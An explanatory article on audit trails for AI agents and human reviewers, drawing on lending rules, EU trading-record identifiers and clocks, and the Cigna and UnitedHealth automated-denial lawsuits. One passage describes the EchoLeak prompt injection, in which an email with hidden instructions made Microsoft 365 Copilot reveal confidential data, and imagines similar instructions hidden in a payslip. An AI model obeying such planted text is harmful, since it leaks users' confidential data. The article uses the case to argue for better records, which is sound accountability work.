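# Audit trails for AI agents and human reviewers: what each record must capture

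## What an audit trail must let someone establish

An audit trail is a time-ordered record, kept as evidence, from which an outsider can reconstruct who or what did something, when, and on what basis. Banks and drug makers have kept such records of human work for decades. Work done by AI agents now needs the same kind of record. These agents are language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) run in a loop with tools that let them take actions. Often a human reviewer makes the final decision by approving, changing or rejecting what the agent proposed. When somebody disputes the outcome months later, the trail must show what the agent and the reviewer each did, and on what basis.

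Imagine a refused loan. In March a woman applies to a bank for $30,000. An agent reads her application, looks up her credit report and recommends refusal. A loan officer approves the recommendation and the bank sends a letter. In November she complains that the bank counted a debt she had already paid off. An investigator would want to know:

- Which officer approved the refusal, with what authority, and which run of which agent wrote the recommendation?
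- Did the credit report still show the old debt, or did the agent misread the report?
- Did the officer see the whole file, or only the agent's summary of it?
- What reasons did the agent and the officer each write down, and do they match the reasons in the letter?
- How long did the recommendation sit on the officer's screen before the approval?
- Which lending policy, which instructions to the agent and which version of the model were in force that afternoon?
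- Has anyone altered the record since March?

### How the agent reaches a recommendation

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training fixes. A model version identifies one fixed set of weights. The model continues the text it is given and retains nothing between calls, so the ordinary software around it, called scaffolding, must supply everything relevant each time.

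In the loan case, that text begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator, here the bank, gives a model before any user's message. The prompt might contain a summary of the bank's lending policy and an instruction to recommend approval or refusal with reasons. The scaffolding then adds the application. Because the model cannot open the credit file itself, it writes a tool call, which is a request to run a program, query a database or change something outside the model. The scaffolding carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model continues from there, perhaps requesting a calculation of repayments against income, and after some rounds of tool calls it writes its recommendation. Session context means everything the decision-maker had in front of it at that moment, including earlier messages, retrieved documents and tool results.

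The record should capture session context separately because text from outside can redirect an agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public advisories left out the details that would explain why the model complied. Investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's outputs to find out. Similarly, if someone hid instructions in a payslip attached to a loan application, the bank's log would not show them if it kept only the applicant's income and the final recommendation.

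### Audit trails and debugging logs

Most software already produces logs. Engineers write debugging logs to find faults, so they record error messages and response times, and can discard the logs once the fault is fixed. An audit trail is for someone who was not there and may have no reason to trust the company. NIST's *audit trail*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as a record sufficient to reconstruct and examine the events leading to an operation, from its inception to its results.

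*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses an invented bank to show how a company can log a great deal and still fail that test. The bank runs an assistant that answers mortgage questions. Months after launch, a customer who followed its advice learns that the product was unsuitable for their income. The bank's investigators need the model version that gave the advice, its prompt templates and settings, the approvals behind the release, and any emergency fixes and the authority for them. In many companies, those facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Developers' tools record datasets, code versions and test scores well but often omit who approved a change, on what conditions and why.

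Ojewale and colleagues therefore want approvals and waivers recorded in the same ledger as the technical events, and they want that ledger to be tamper-evident, so that later changes can be detected, though not necessarily prevented. They concede that a trail establishes the order of events without showing that one caused another. Their bank still has to read its conversation logs and interview staff to learn why this customer got bad advice.

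The trade publication TechTarget uses "audit trail" more narrowly, for the bare record that a user logged in or an approval went through. It uses "decision trail" for a record that also preserves what evidence was available and what the reviewer saw, accepted or questioned. The second term is hardly needed if an audit trail has to show on what basis someone acted, but the complaint behind it is fair, because many systems can prove that an officer clicked "approve" and cannot reproduce the screen the officer was looking at.

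### The fields

Seven fields cover the investigator's questions. Each applies to both kinds of decision-maker, with different contents.

| Field | AI agent | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Operator, agent and run identifier; the person or organisation whose permissions it used | Name, role and authority to approve |
| Inputs | The application and credit report as the agent received them | The recommendation, and the documents the officer opened |
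| Outputs | Every tool call and the final recommendation | Approval, change or rejection, with any edits |
| Stated reasoning | Reasoning written along the way; reasons in the recommendation | The officer's note, if there is one |
| Timestamps | Start, each tool call, final text | Opening of the case and moment of decision |
| Session context | The full text supplied to the model, system prompt included | The screen as it stood; the rest is memory |
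| Model and prompt versions | Exact model version, system prompt version and settings | Versions of the lending policy and the review software |

The session context includes the inputs, which are the items someone supplied for this decision, and anything else that was present, such as a message from earlier in the session.

Identity is hard to establish because agents usually work under a delegated identity, acting with permissions that belong to a person or an organisation. If the agent queries the credit database through the officer's account, the database will log the officer's name for a search the officer never made. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, treats delegation as a problem of trust boundaries, since an agent can carry out a dangerous instruction from a user whose login is genuine. A correct username therefore does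 not show whether the person or the agent acted, or who wanted the action.

Software often calls a model by an alias, a name that the provider can point at a different version without the customer changing anything. A log that holds only the alias doesn't show which weights produced the text. Ezell and colleagues ask for incident reports to include the exact model and system version, plus settings such as the temperature (which controls how varied the output is) and the random seed, because an investigator may want to run the case again.

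Commercial checklists are similar. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, written for corporate security chiefs, lists the agent's identifier, model version, input, output, tool calls and whether each action succeeded. It also lists a record of how the model made its decision, which a text log cannot provide. The log can hold stated reasoning, the explanation a person or a model writes down for a decision, but that explanation may differ from what caused the decision.

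### What lending law already asks for

US lenders must already keep part of this record. *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, a section of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule on equal credit opportunity, requires a lender that refuses credit to a consumer to keep the file for 25 months after notifying the applicant. The file includes the application, any other recorded information used to evaluate it, the notice of refusal and the statement of specific reasons. The section does not require the name of the employee who decided or the version of any software.

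Under an official comment on the rule, a lender whose computer system decides mechanically, using only the items someone typed in, may keep just those items and need not store the whole written application. This makes sense for a scoring formula with a fixed list of inputs but fits an agent badly, since an agent may read the free text of the application and fetch documents that nobody typed in. The safer reading is that everything in the session context counts as information used in the evaluation. The CFPB issued a circular on refusals that rest on complex algorithms, but CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that it withdrew the document in May 2025.

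The Apple Card inquiry shows how much an investigator can establish from such files. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had offered him 20 times the limit it offered his wife, although they filed joint tax returns, and that customer service could not explain why. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department read several thousand pages of records, interviewed witnesses and complainants, and asked Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department. The bank could name the factors behind every one of these decisions, such as credit score, income, debt and missed payments, and none was unlawful.

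The individual files were enough to answer the individual complaints, but not to show whether the bank treated women worse as a group. To test that, the department ran a regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It found no violation of fair lending law, though it faulted the bank for telling its customers too little. A bank that may have to answer a charge of discrimination therefore needs to keep its records in a form that lets someone compare thousands of them.

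### The older model for human records

Drug regulation has the most developed rules for recording what people do at a computer. 21 CFR Part 11, which dates from 1997, sets the conditions under which the US Food and Drug Administration trusts electronic records and signatures as it would paper records and handwritten signatures. According to FDA (2024), the computer must record the date and time of every operator entry that creates, modifies or deletes a record, and a change must not obscure the earlier entry. If an analyst corrects a weight from 4.1 to 4.7 milligrams, the 4.1 must stay readable. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. Each signature belongs to one person and may not be reused by anyone else. These requirements were unchanged in June 2026 (eCFR, *§ 11.10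 Controls for closed systems*; eCFR, *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations*). According to the law firm Duane Morris, the agency also tells companies in its guidance to review audit trails as often as the regulations require them to review the underlying data.

The requirement to state what a signature means is the part most worth borrowing. A loan officer's click might mean "I checked the file and agree" or only "I have seen this", and the difference will matter a good deal in November. But Part 11 does not require signers to give their reasons or list what they read. It relies on each signature belonging to an identifiable person who can be asked. If an agent approved a record through an officer's login, that arrangement would fail, because the trail would attribute the approval to someone who had not acted.

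### A person and an agent as sources of evidence

In November the loan officer can still be found, and an investigator can ask her what she looked at and why she agreed. If she was careless, the bank can discipline her. Ojewale and colleagues' conditions for accountability include an identifiable actor who can be questioned and may face consequences. But little of what she read and thought was written down. The system may show that she opened the case at 14:02 and approved it at 14:03, but not which lines she read. Her own account, eight months later, relies on her memory of one file among hundreds, and she has a personal interest in the answer.

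The situation is nearly the reverse for the agent. Its text inputs and outputs can be captured in full, but they may not be kept. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the companies deploying agents store them by default. They report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which the provider stored nothing unless the law required it. A bank that relied on a 30-day copy would have lost the March transcript by the end of April, nearly two years before its own 25-month retention duty ended.

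A model's name doesn't identify which agent acted, because many copies of the same model version run at once, for different customers and under different system prompts. One job may also involve several agents. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a task spread over thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had already pointed out that investigators may have to combine the logs of different agents when one continues another's work. They can only do that if each log includes an identifier that links it to the others.

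By November, the provider may have withdrawn the model version that handled the case. Even if that version is still available, a new run retains nothing from March, so its answer to the question would not be a recollection. Given the old transcript, the model will write a plausible account of it, much as any other reader could. Rerunning the original case gives better evidence, provided the bank kept the full context and settings, though the output can vary between runs.

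The agent also bears no legal responsibility. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) notes that current US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, and that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed statutes to keep it that way. In a Canadian case, Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. In Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal read the airline's defence as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the idea and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. The evidence of what the chatbot had written was Moffatt's own screenshot, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot.

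It is less settled which company should pay when one firm builds an agent and another runs it. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a bill announced in the US Senate in October 2026 that could make both firms liable, under civil and criminal law, when an agent hacks something. It also reports that one large provider's commercial terms hold the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. If the entry for the refused loan contained only "decided by: AI agent", the applicant would have nobody to pursue. The identity field must name the bank that ran the agent, the provider that supplied the model, and the officer who approved the result.

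## EU trading records: a person or an algorithm in the same field

An exchange can receive several thousand orders in a second, some from people and some from programs. If an order looks like an attempt to manipulate a price, the regulator has to find out which person or program was behind it. EU law has required investment firms to record this since January 2018. The rules come from the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), a companion regulation (MiFIR), and technical standards that the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) drafts and the European Commission adopts.

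Under ESMA's reporting guidelines (2016), a firm's transaction report must reach its national regulator by the end of the working day after the trade. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) lists what the report must contain. Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm inside the firm that decided to buy or sell a particular share, bond or other instrument. Field 59 identifies the person or algorithm that chose the exchange, any intermediary and the other conditions of the order. Both fields accept either a person's national identifier or an algorithm's code. The European Commission requires this because either a person or an algorithm may be responsible for market abuse, and supervisors need to be able to trace both.

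The firm fills in the decision field only when it trades for itself or under a mandate to choose investments for a client. It leaves the field empty if the client made the decision.

### How a person and an algorithm get their identifiers

A person's identifier starts with a two-letter country code, followed by a national number such as a Spanish tax number or a US passport number. For some nationalities, the firm has to construct the second part from the date of birth and the first five letters of the first name and surname. ESMA gives the example of Anne-Marie Berg, an invented client born on 3 December 1963 with French and Swedish nationality. FR comes before SE in the alphabet, and France uses the constructed form, so her identifier is FR19631203ANNEMBERG#, where the # pads her four-letter surname to five characters.

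An algorithm has no passport, so the firm invents a code for it. The European Commission sets three conditions:

- The firm must use a different code for each set of program code or trading strategy, regardless of the instruments or markets it trades.
- Once the firm has assigned a code to an algorithm, or to a version of it, it must use that code consistently.
- The code must be unique over time, so the firm cannot retire an algorithm and give its code to a new one.

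The last condition matters most in disputes over old trades. If a firm reused the identification code of a program it had switched off in 2024, someone investigating a trade from that year could examine the wrong software. The UK kept all three conditions after leaving the EU, and they appear in the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook under *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*.

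Berg's identifier stays the same if she moves to another firm, so a regulator can collect her trades from both. An algorithm's code has meaning only within the firm that created it, so two firms running the same purchased software will normally report it under unrelated codes.

The conditions also allow a code to stand for a strategy, which can stay the same while its program is rewritten many times. An investigator may therefore need the time of the trade and the firm's list of software changes, as well as the code, to work out which version was running.

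### When more than one decided

Suppose an investment committee of five votes to buy a bond. The decision field can name only one of them. The European Commission requires the firm to name the person who took primary responsibility, using criteria the firm set beforehand, such as a rule that the fund's lead manager always counts as responsible. Because the rule has to exist before the trade, the firm cannot wait until a trade goes wrong and then pick the most junior member of the committee. The field omits the other four, so if one of them had inside information, the regulator would have to learn that from minutes or emails.

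The execution rule also covers a person and an algorithm acting together. The firm must decide which of them was primarily responsible, again by criteria set in advance, and report only that one. The FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for execution of a transaction* has the same provision for the UK. The article on investment decisions covers decisions made by several people, but not a case where a program proposes a purchase and a person agrees to it.

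A separate field gives the country of the branch that supervises the person responsible for execution. ESMA tells firms to leave this field empty if an algorithm executed the trade. The regulator then has to ask the firm who was in charge of the algorithm.

### One order through the fields

Firms that use high-frequency techniques, in which computers send and cancel orders at great speed, must keep a fuller record of each order. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which governs algorithmic trading, distinguishes algorithms that choose what to buy or sell from those that carry out the order. The FCA's *Content and format of order records as referred to in Article 28* is the UK copy of the regulation's template.

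Imagine that Anne-Marie Berg is a trader at such a firm, which is investing its own money. One morning she decides to buy 20,000 shares in a manufacturer at no more than €41.20 each. She hands the order to an algorithm that the firm calls EXEC-04, which splits it into small pieces and chooses when and where to send them. For the first piece to trade, the main entries would be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
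| Client identification code | Empty, because there is no client |
| Investment decision within firm | FR19631203ANNEMBERG# |
| Initial order designation | A-20617 |
| Buy-sell indicator | BUYI |
| Price and initial quantity | 41.20 euros; 20,000 shares |
| Date and time of the decision to deal | 12 November 2026, 10:15:07 UTC, with fractions of a second if the clock rules require them |
| Additional information from the client | Empty |
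| Execution within firm | EXEC-04 |
| Order receiver | The exchange's market code |
| Traded quantity | 500 shares |

The same two identifiers go into the transaction report, and the exchange holds them as well. *Identification of the relevant parties*, an article of the order-book standard retained in UK law, requires trading venues to record the person or algorithm responsible for the decision and the execution for all orders, including those that never result in a trade. The exchange's copy is useful because some manipulators place orders they intend to cancel, and because a firm cannot quietly alter a record that someone else keeps.

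If a takeover bid for the manufacturer became public that afternoon, an investigator would want to question Berg, who chose the share. If the complaint was that a burst of small orders had pushed up the price, the investigator would start with EXEC-04 and the people who maintain it. The two fields take little effort to fill in, and they let the investigator separate these inquiries.

Suppose that another algorithm, SIGNAL-12, picked the share, the price and the quantity, and that Berg looked at the proposal and clicked "approve". The firm has to enter either SIGNAL-12 or Berg as the decision-maker, and the template has no separate field for an approver. The trading record is therefore a poor fit for the case of the loan officer and the agent, where the roles are divided in the same way.

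### Clocks

The time in Berg's record is only useful if the firm's clock matches everyone else's. Until 2026, the clock requirements were in Delegated Regulation 2017/574. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025), later numbered 2025/1155, repealed that regulation from 2 March 2026, and its own clock rules apply from the same day. A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ*, a law firm's notice, gives the same dates.

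The rules set two numbers for each kind of trading. Divergence is how far a clock may stray from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the international reference. Granularity is the smallest unit of time in which the firm records an event. An annex by the European Commission gives these limits for firms that trade on a venue:

| Activity | Maximum divergence from UTC | Granularity |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency algorithmic trading | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds or better |
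| Voice trading | 1 second | 1 second or better |

The one-second limits also apply to privately negotiated trades and to systems where a person has to answer a request for a price. The 2017 rules required high-frequency firms to record time in steps of 1 microsecond (a millionth of a second), and the FCA's UK copy of the rules still does. The EU has since reduced the steps to 0.1 microseconds but has not changed the permitted divergence.

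The European Commission explains the difference between the two rows by the events each record has to put in order. When several thousand orders arrive each second, timestamps in whole seconds can't show which came first. Traders who agree a deal by telephone rarely produce many events within one second. Somebody also has to enter the deal in the system afterwards, so extra decimal places would reflect when it was entered rather than when it was agreed. A more exact clock would cost money without making the record more accurate.

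Even under the strict limits, two high-frequency firms can both comply while their clocks are 200 microseconds apart, one running fast and the other slow. Timestamps in steps of 0.1 microseconds can therefore put events in order on a single clock, but they cannot show which of two firms acted first if both acted almost simultaneously. Timestamps can also lose precision when data moves between systems. ESMA's *Consolidated Tape Provider (CTP)* (2026), an answer to a question about the EU's planned combined feed of market data, accepts timestamps with six decimal places, which is whole microseconds.

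Firms must also be able to identify the exact point where their systems apply a timestamp, show that this point stays the same, and review the arrangement every year. An agent's log needs a similar rule because the model requests a tool call at one time and the database responds at another, and a log that mixes the two times can put events in the wrong order.

An agent that takes several seconds to write a recommendation doesn't need timestamps in microseconds, but timestamps in minutes are too coarse for the person who reviews it. In the loan case, the bank's system showed that the officer opened the file at 14:02 and approved it at 14:03, so the time between the two could have been anything from one second to almost two minutes. With timestamps in seconds, which the EU requires for voice trading, the investigator could have worked out how long the officer took.

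### The trader's approval and changes to the software

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) addresses the case of a trader who approves what a program proposes. Its guidance to firms and national regulators is not binding, but it shows how supervisors are likely to read the law. The briefing followed an inquiry into firms' controls that ESMA and the national regulators carried out after a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022.

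MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading with "limited or no human intervention". According to ESMA, trading is algorithmic if a program determines the timing, the price, the quantity or whether to place the order, even if a trader approves every order. The definition excludes programs that only send orders to an exchange. It also excludes programs that only point out opportunities to a trader, provided that the execution isn't algorithmic.

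On this reading, the rules for algorithmic trading apply if a language model fills in the quantity and the trader only clicks, but not if the model writes a memo recommending a share and the trader then sets the terms and places the order by hand. The regulator therefore needs to know what was on the screen when the trader first saw it, which the order record does not preserve. The briefing establishes that the firm must follow these rules when Berg approves an order from SIGNAL-12, but it does not settle whose identifier belongs in the decision field, so the firm still has to choose which of the two to report.

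The 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading already required firms to keep a record of software changes. *General Organisational Requirements*, the chapter on testing in the regulation's UK copy, requires the record to show when a material change was made, who made it, who approved it and what kind of change it was. ESMA's briefing now describes a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or legal compliance. Firms must timestamp, approve and record every such change. Examples include new pricing rules, a different data feed, a change of outside supplier, and retraining a machine-learning component. ESMA also warns that small recalibrations, each too minor to trigger a test, can add up to a material change over time.

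An investigator needs both the report and this change record to work backwards from a trade. The report gives the algorithm's code, EXEC-04, and a time, and the change record shows which version was running then and who had approved it. The bank in Ojewale and colleagues' example lacked such a link between a disputed answer and the approvals behind the system that produced it.

### Revisions and a copy for crypto-assets

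ESMA consulted on changes to the reporting rules in October 2024, but the identity fields have so far stayed in place. Its *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting under Art. 26* (2025) proposes no changes, because firms already had to report many of the same trades under three overlapping sets of EU rules. The existing standards for transaction reports and exchanges' order books remain in force until a revision applies.

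A larger reform may follow. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026), published in July, recommends a single framework under which firms would report each transaction once. ESMA proposes to keep the information that supervisors use and reconsider data of little value to them, but it has not yet reviewed individual fields. According to CMS's *ESMA* (2026), a law firm's notice, the next steps depend on legislation that was still under negotiation.

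The EU has copied the design into its newer rules for crypto-assets. A 2025 regulation, reproduced in Springlex's *Identification of the parties involved in the order* (2025), requires trading platforms to record the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and for the execution. If several people made the decision, the platform records the one with primary responsibility. Springlex's *Identification of a person or computer algorithm determining conditions for the execution* (2025) reproduces a similar rule for firms that carry out crypto trades. The copied rules are not evidence of how often the two identifiers have settled a case.

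### What the code leaves out

The order record for EXEC-04 contains no market data and no explanation of why the algorithm acted when it did. The template has a free-text field, but it is for client instructions. Berg's entry, in the same field as the algorithm's, identifies her but doesn't record what she had read or why she liked the share, so the regulator learns equally little about her reasons.

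The firm can fill in what the record leaves out by interviewing the person or testing the conventional algorithm. If it has kept the program, its settings and the market data from that morning, an engineer can rerun EXEC-04 and see what makes it send an order. A short code can therefore be enough, because it refers to something the firm can examine. ESMA relies on the same idea when it insists that algorithms be testable and controllable, and that a firm be able to tell one trading strategy from another.

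These requirements are hard to apply to a general-purpose language model. Suppose the firm replaces SIGNAL-12 with an agent that reads the news and proposes trades. The agent's behaviour depends on the model's weights, the system prompt, the tools and the articles it reads. If the firm rewrites the prompt so that the agent bets on falling prices instead of rising ones, it has a new strategy without changing the program or the weights. The firm could keep one identification code for everything the agent does, or create a new one for every prompt. ESMA already sees both faults with ordinary algorithms, as some firms lump many activities together as one strategy while others claim to have thousands.

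Testing is also harder, because a rerun needs the full session context and can still give a different result. ESMA says that trading algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. The agent's stated reasoning would not be a sufficient explanation.

The firm may not know that its algorithm has changed. If it calls the model by an alias and the provider switches that alias to new weights, the change record will have no entry, because nobody at the firm made or approved a change. (The cases of Grok and Claude involve changes behind an unchanged model name.) ESMA holds the firm solely responsible for algorithms it buys, and expects its contracts to give it enough information to demonstrate compliance. In practice, the firm would have to fix the model version or require the provider to announce every change.

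Neither MiFID II nor its standard on algorithmic trading deals specifically with AI, as the briefing acknowledges. The EU's AI Act, which in some cases requires a record of the people who verified a result, does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk. A firm could still keep better records under the present wording. It could assign one code to each combination of model version, system prompt and tools, and issue a new code whenever any of them changed, so that the code again identified a specific configuration. It could also store the session context under the order number.

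The regulator still could not tell from the reports which firms were using the same model. If twenty firms used one model and all sold a share after it misread a headline, their reports would contain twenty unrelated codes. To find the common cause, the regulator would have to ask each firm which model it was running.

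## US health insurance reviews: what the log of a human reviewer shows

A trading record names the person who made a decision, but an investigator has to ask that person what they read. Disputes over refused medical claims in the United States often depend on what the reviewer read. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it for medical reasons. Insurers employ doctors called medical directors to do this, and a director's name appears on the refusal letter. In two large lawsuits, patients allege that Cigna and UnitedHealth let software make these decisions instead of doctors.

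### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In the autumn of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor with persistent bone pain, had a blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill because it considered the test not "medically necessary". Cheryl Dopke, a Cigna medical director, signed the denial letter. In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation working with The Capitol Forum, reported how Cigna had handled the claim.

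Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It had a list of tests and treatments, each with the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. The software checked the procedure and diagnosis codes on a doctor's bill against this list. If they matched, Cigna paid automatically. If they didn't, the software marked the claim for refusal and sent it to a medical director, who signed refusals in batches.

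Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said 50 claims took ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

The reporters also saw an internal spreadsheet with the number of PxDx cases each director had handled. The former doctors said these were all refusals. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of review in total.

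Dopke alone refused 121,000 claims in January and February, which had about 40 working days. Even if she had done nothing else for eight hours on each of those days, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken about 10,000 hours, or five years full-time. The number of refusals is therefore strong evidence that she spent little time on each claim, even without the disputed figure of 1.2 seconds.

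The average is harder to interpret. A director who spends one minute on a batch of 50 claims averages 1.2 seconds per claim, whether she glances at every claim or spends the minute reading one and signs the other 49 unread. To tell which she did, an investigator would need the size of the batch and the time she opened each claim.

Averages are also easy to misstate. ProPublica's article included a counter of the claims that Cigna's doctors could have refused while the reader had the page open. A copy in the files of the North Dakota Legislature (2025) shows 6,618 claims after 5,515 seconds, or 1.2 claims per second. An average of 1.2 seconds per claim would have produced about 4,600.

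When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. A deficiency would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Both of Cigna's letters included a doctor's name, but van Terheyden could not tell from the name or the date how the doctor had reached the decision.

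### Cigna's reply and the court's rulings

Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payment for about 50 common, low-cost tests and treatments. The review happens after treatment, so it does not keep anyone from getting care, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill patients for refused claims. In a separate list of facts, Cigna said it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that a doctor can resubmit a refused claim with an updated code. It also said its medical directors do review the claims whose codes don't match, and have no incentive to refuse them.

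In its reply to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. An audit trail needs to record the software's recommendation whether or not the software is called an algorithm.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the patients allege "superficial rubber-stamping", and Cigna responds that the figure of 1.2 seconds is inaccurate and would not support their case anyway. Cigna says its directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. It says they could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical evidence. Cigna's list does not mention the patient's medical record, so part of the dispute is over whether checking codes against a policy counts as a doctor's review.

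A federal judge in the Eastern District of California addressed that point in March 2025, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. The patients allege that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge held that such a promise does not allow an algorithm to make the decision, even if a director "pushes the button". The ruling interprets the plan's wording. It is not a finding that Cigna's directors merely pushed a button, because a judge generally assumes at this stage of a case that the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

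The judge did settle one factual question from a record. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy. No such letter existed for three of the six plaintiffs, who offered no evidence to the contrary. The judge concluded that PxDx had not handled their insurance claims and dismissed two of their three legal claims.

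A letter also hurt the case of another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch. The judge ruled that two of his claims came too late, partly because his own complaint described a 2016 letter that mentioned PxDx. A month after the ruling, Cigna denied having sent him that letter.

The case has not reached trial. According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that the parties filed in August, two named plaintiffs remained, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and trial was set for November 2027. On 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

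### What the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose

The UnitedHealth case involves a prediction rather than a list of codes. It concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* summarises the complaint, filed in November 2023. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle and went to a nursing facility to recover. UnitedHealth stopped paying while a therapist's notes still recorded weak and paralysed muscles. Lokken paid about $150,000 for his care before he died.

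The plaintiffs blame nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It estimates how long a patient will need to stay by comparing the patient with about six million others in its database. The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from these estimates. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days.

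According to the same newsletter, the "90% error rate" often cited in coverage of the case comes from the complaint and is the share of appealed refusals that UnitedHealth reversed. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and they may have had unusually strong cases, so the figure does not give the error rate for all refusals.

UnitedHealth denies that it used nH Predict to refuse care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar professionals) use the program to plan a patient's discharge and to help choose when to check whether the patient still needs the facility. According to the memorandum, a coordinator may approve more care but may not refuse it. Doubtful cases go to a medical director, who applies Medicare's criteria without relying on the prediction.

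Even if this account is right, the prediction can affect the outcome, because it influences when someone first asks whether payment should stop. A log that starts when the medical director opens the case would not record that step.

The presiding judge dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims but let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the remaining question is who or what made them. To answer it, the plaintiffs asked for seven categories of documents and information. A magistrate judge ruled on each category in the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* of 9 March 2026 (US District Court for the District of Minnesota).

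| Category | What UnitedHealth must provide | What the judge refused or narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| A. Policies and procedures | Policies and training for nursing-facility claims since January 2017; documents that discuss nH Predict | Documents on compliance with general medical standards; types of facility where naviHealth doesn't use the program |
| B. Development of nH Predict | How it works, its goals and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions; names of those who developed and approved it | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
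| C. Purchase of naviHealth and finances | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle these claims, and on expected savings | General figures for value, revenue and profit |
| D. Investigations | Records of government investigations into nH Predict or other AI tools for these claims | Internal investigations concerning other algorithms or AI tools |
| E. Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and disciplinary documents for care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations, since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
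| F. Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| G. Employees behind the refusals | Names and contact details of directors and coordinators for 300 patients; names of everyone who trained such staff to use nH Predict | The names of all the employees involved, who number in the thousands |

The order gives the plaintiffs access to evidence, but the judge left for later the question of whether nH Predict made any decision. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) extended the deadline for the reviewers' names and the investigation records to 6 May. In September the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts.

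The judge found the source code irrelevant to the contract claims. It could show how nH Predict arrived at 17 days for a patient, but not whether a doctor then decided independently. She denied the request for the program's medical guidelines for the same reason. A patient trying to prove that a refusal of coverage was medically wrong, rather than made by the wrong party, would have a stronger argument for seeing the guidelines.

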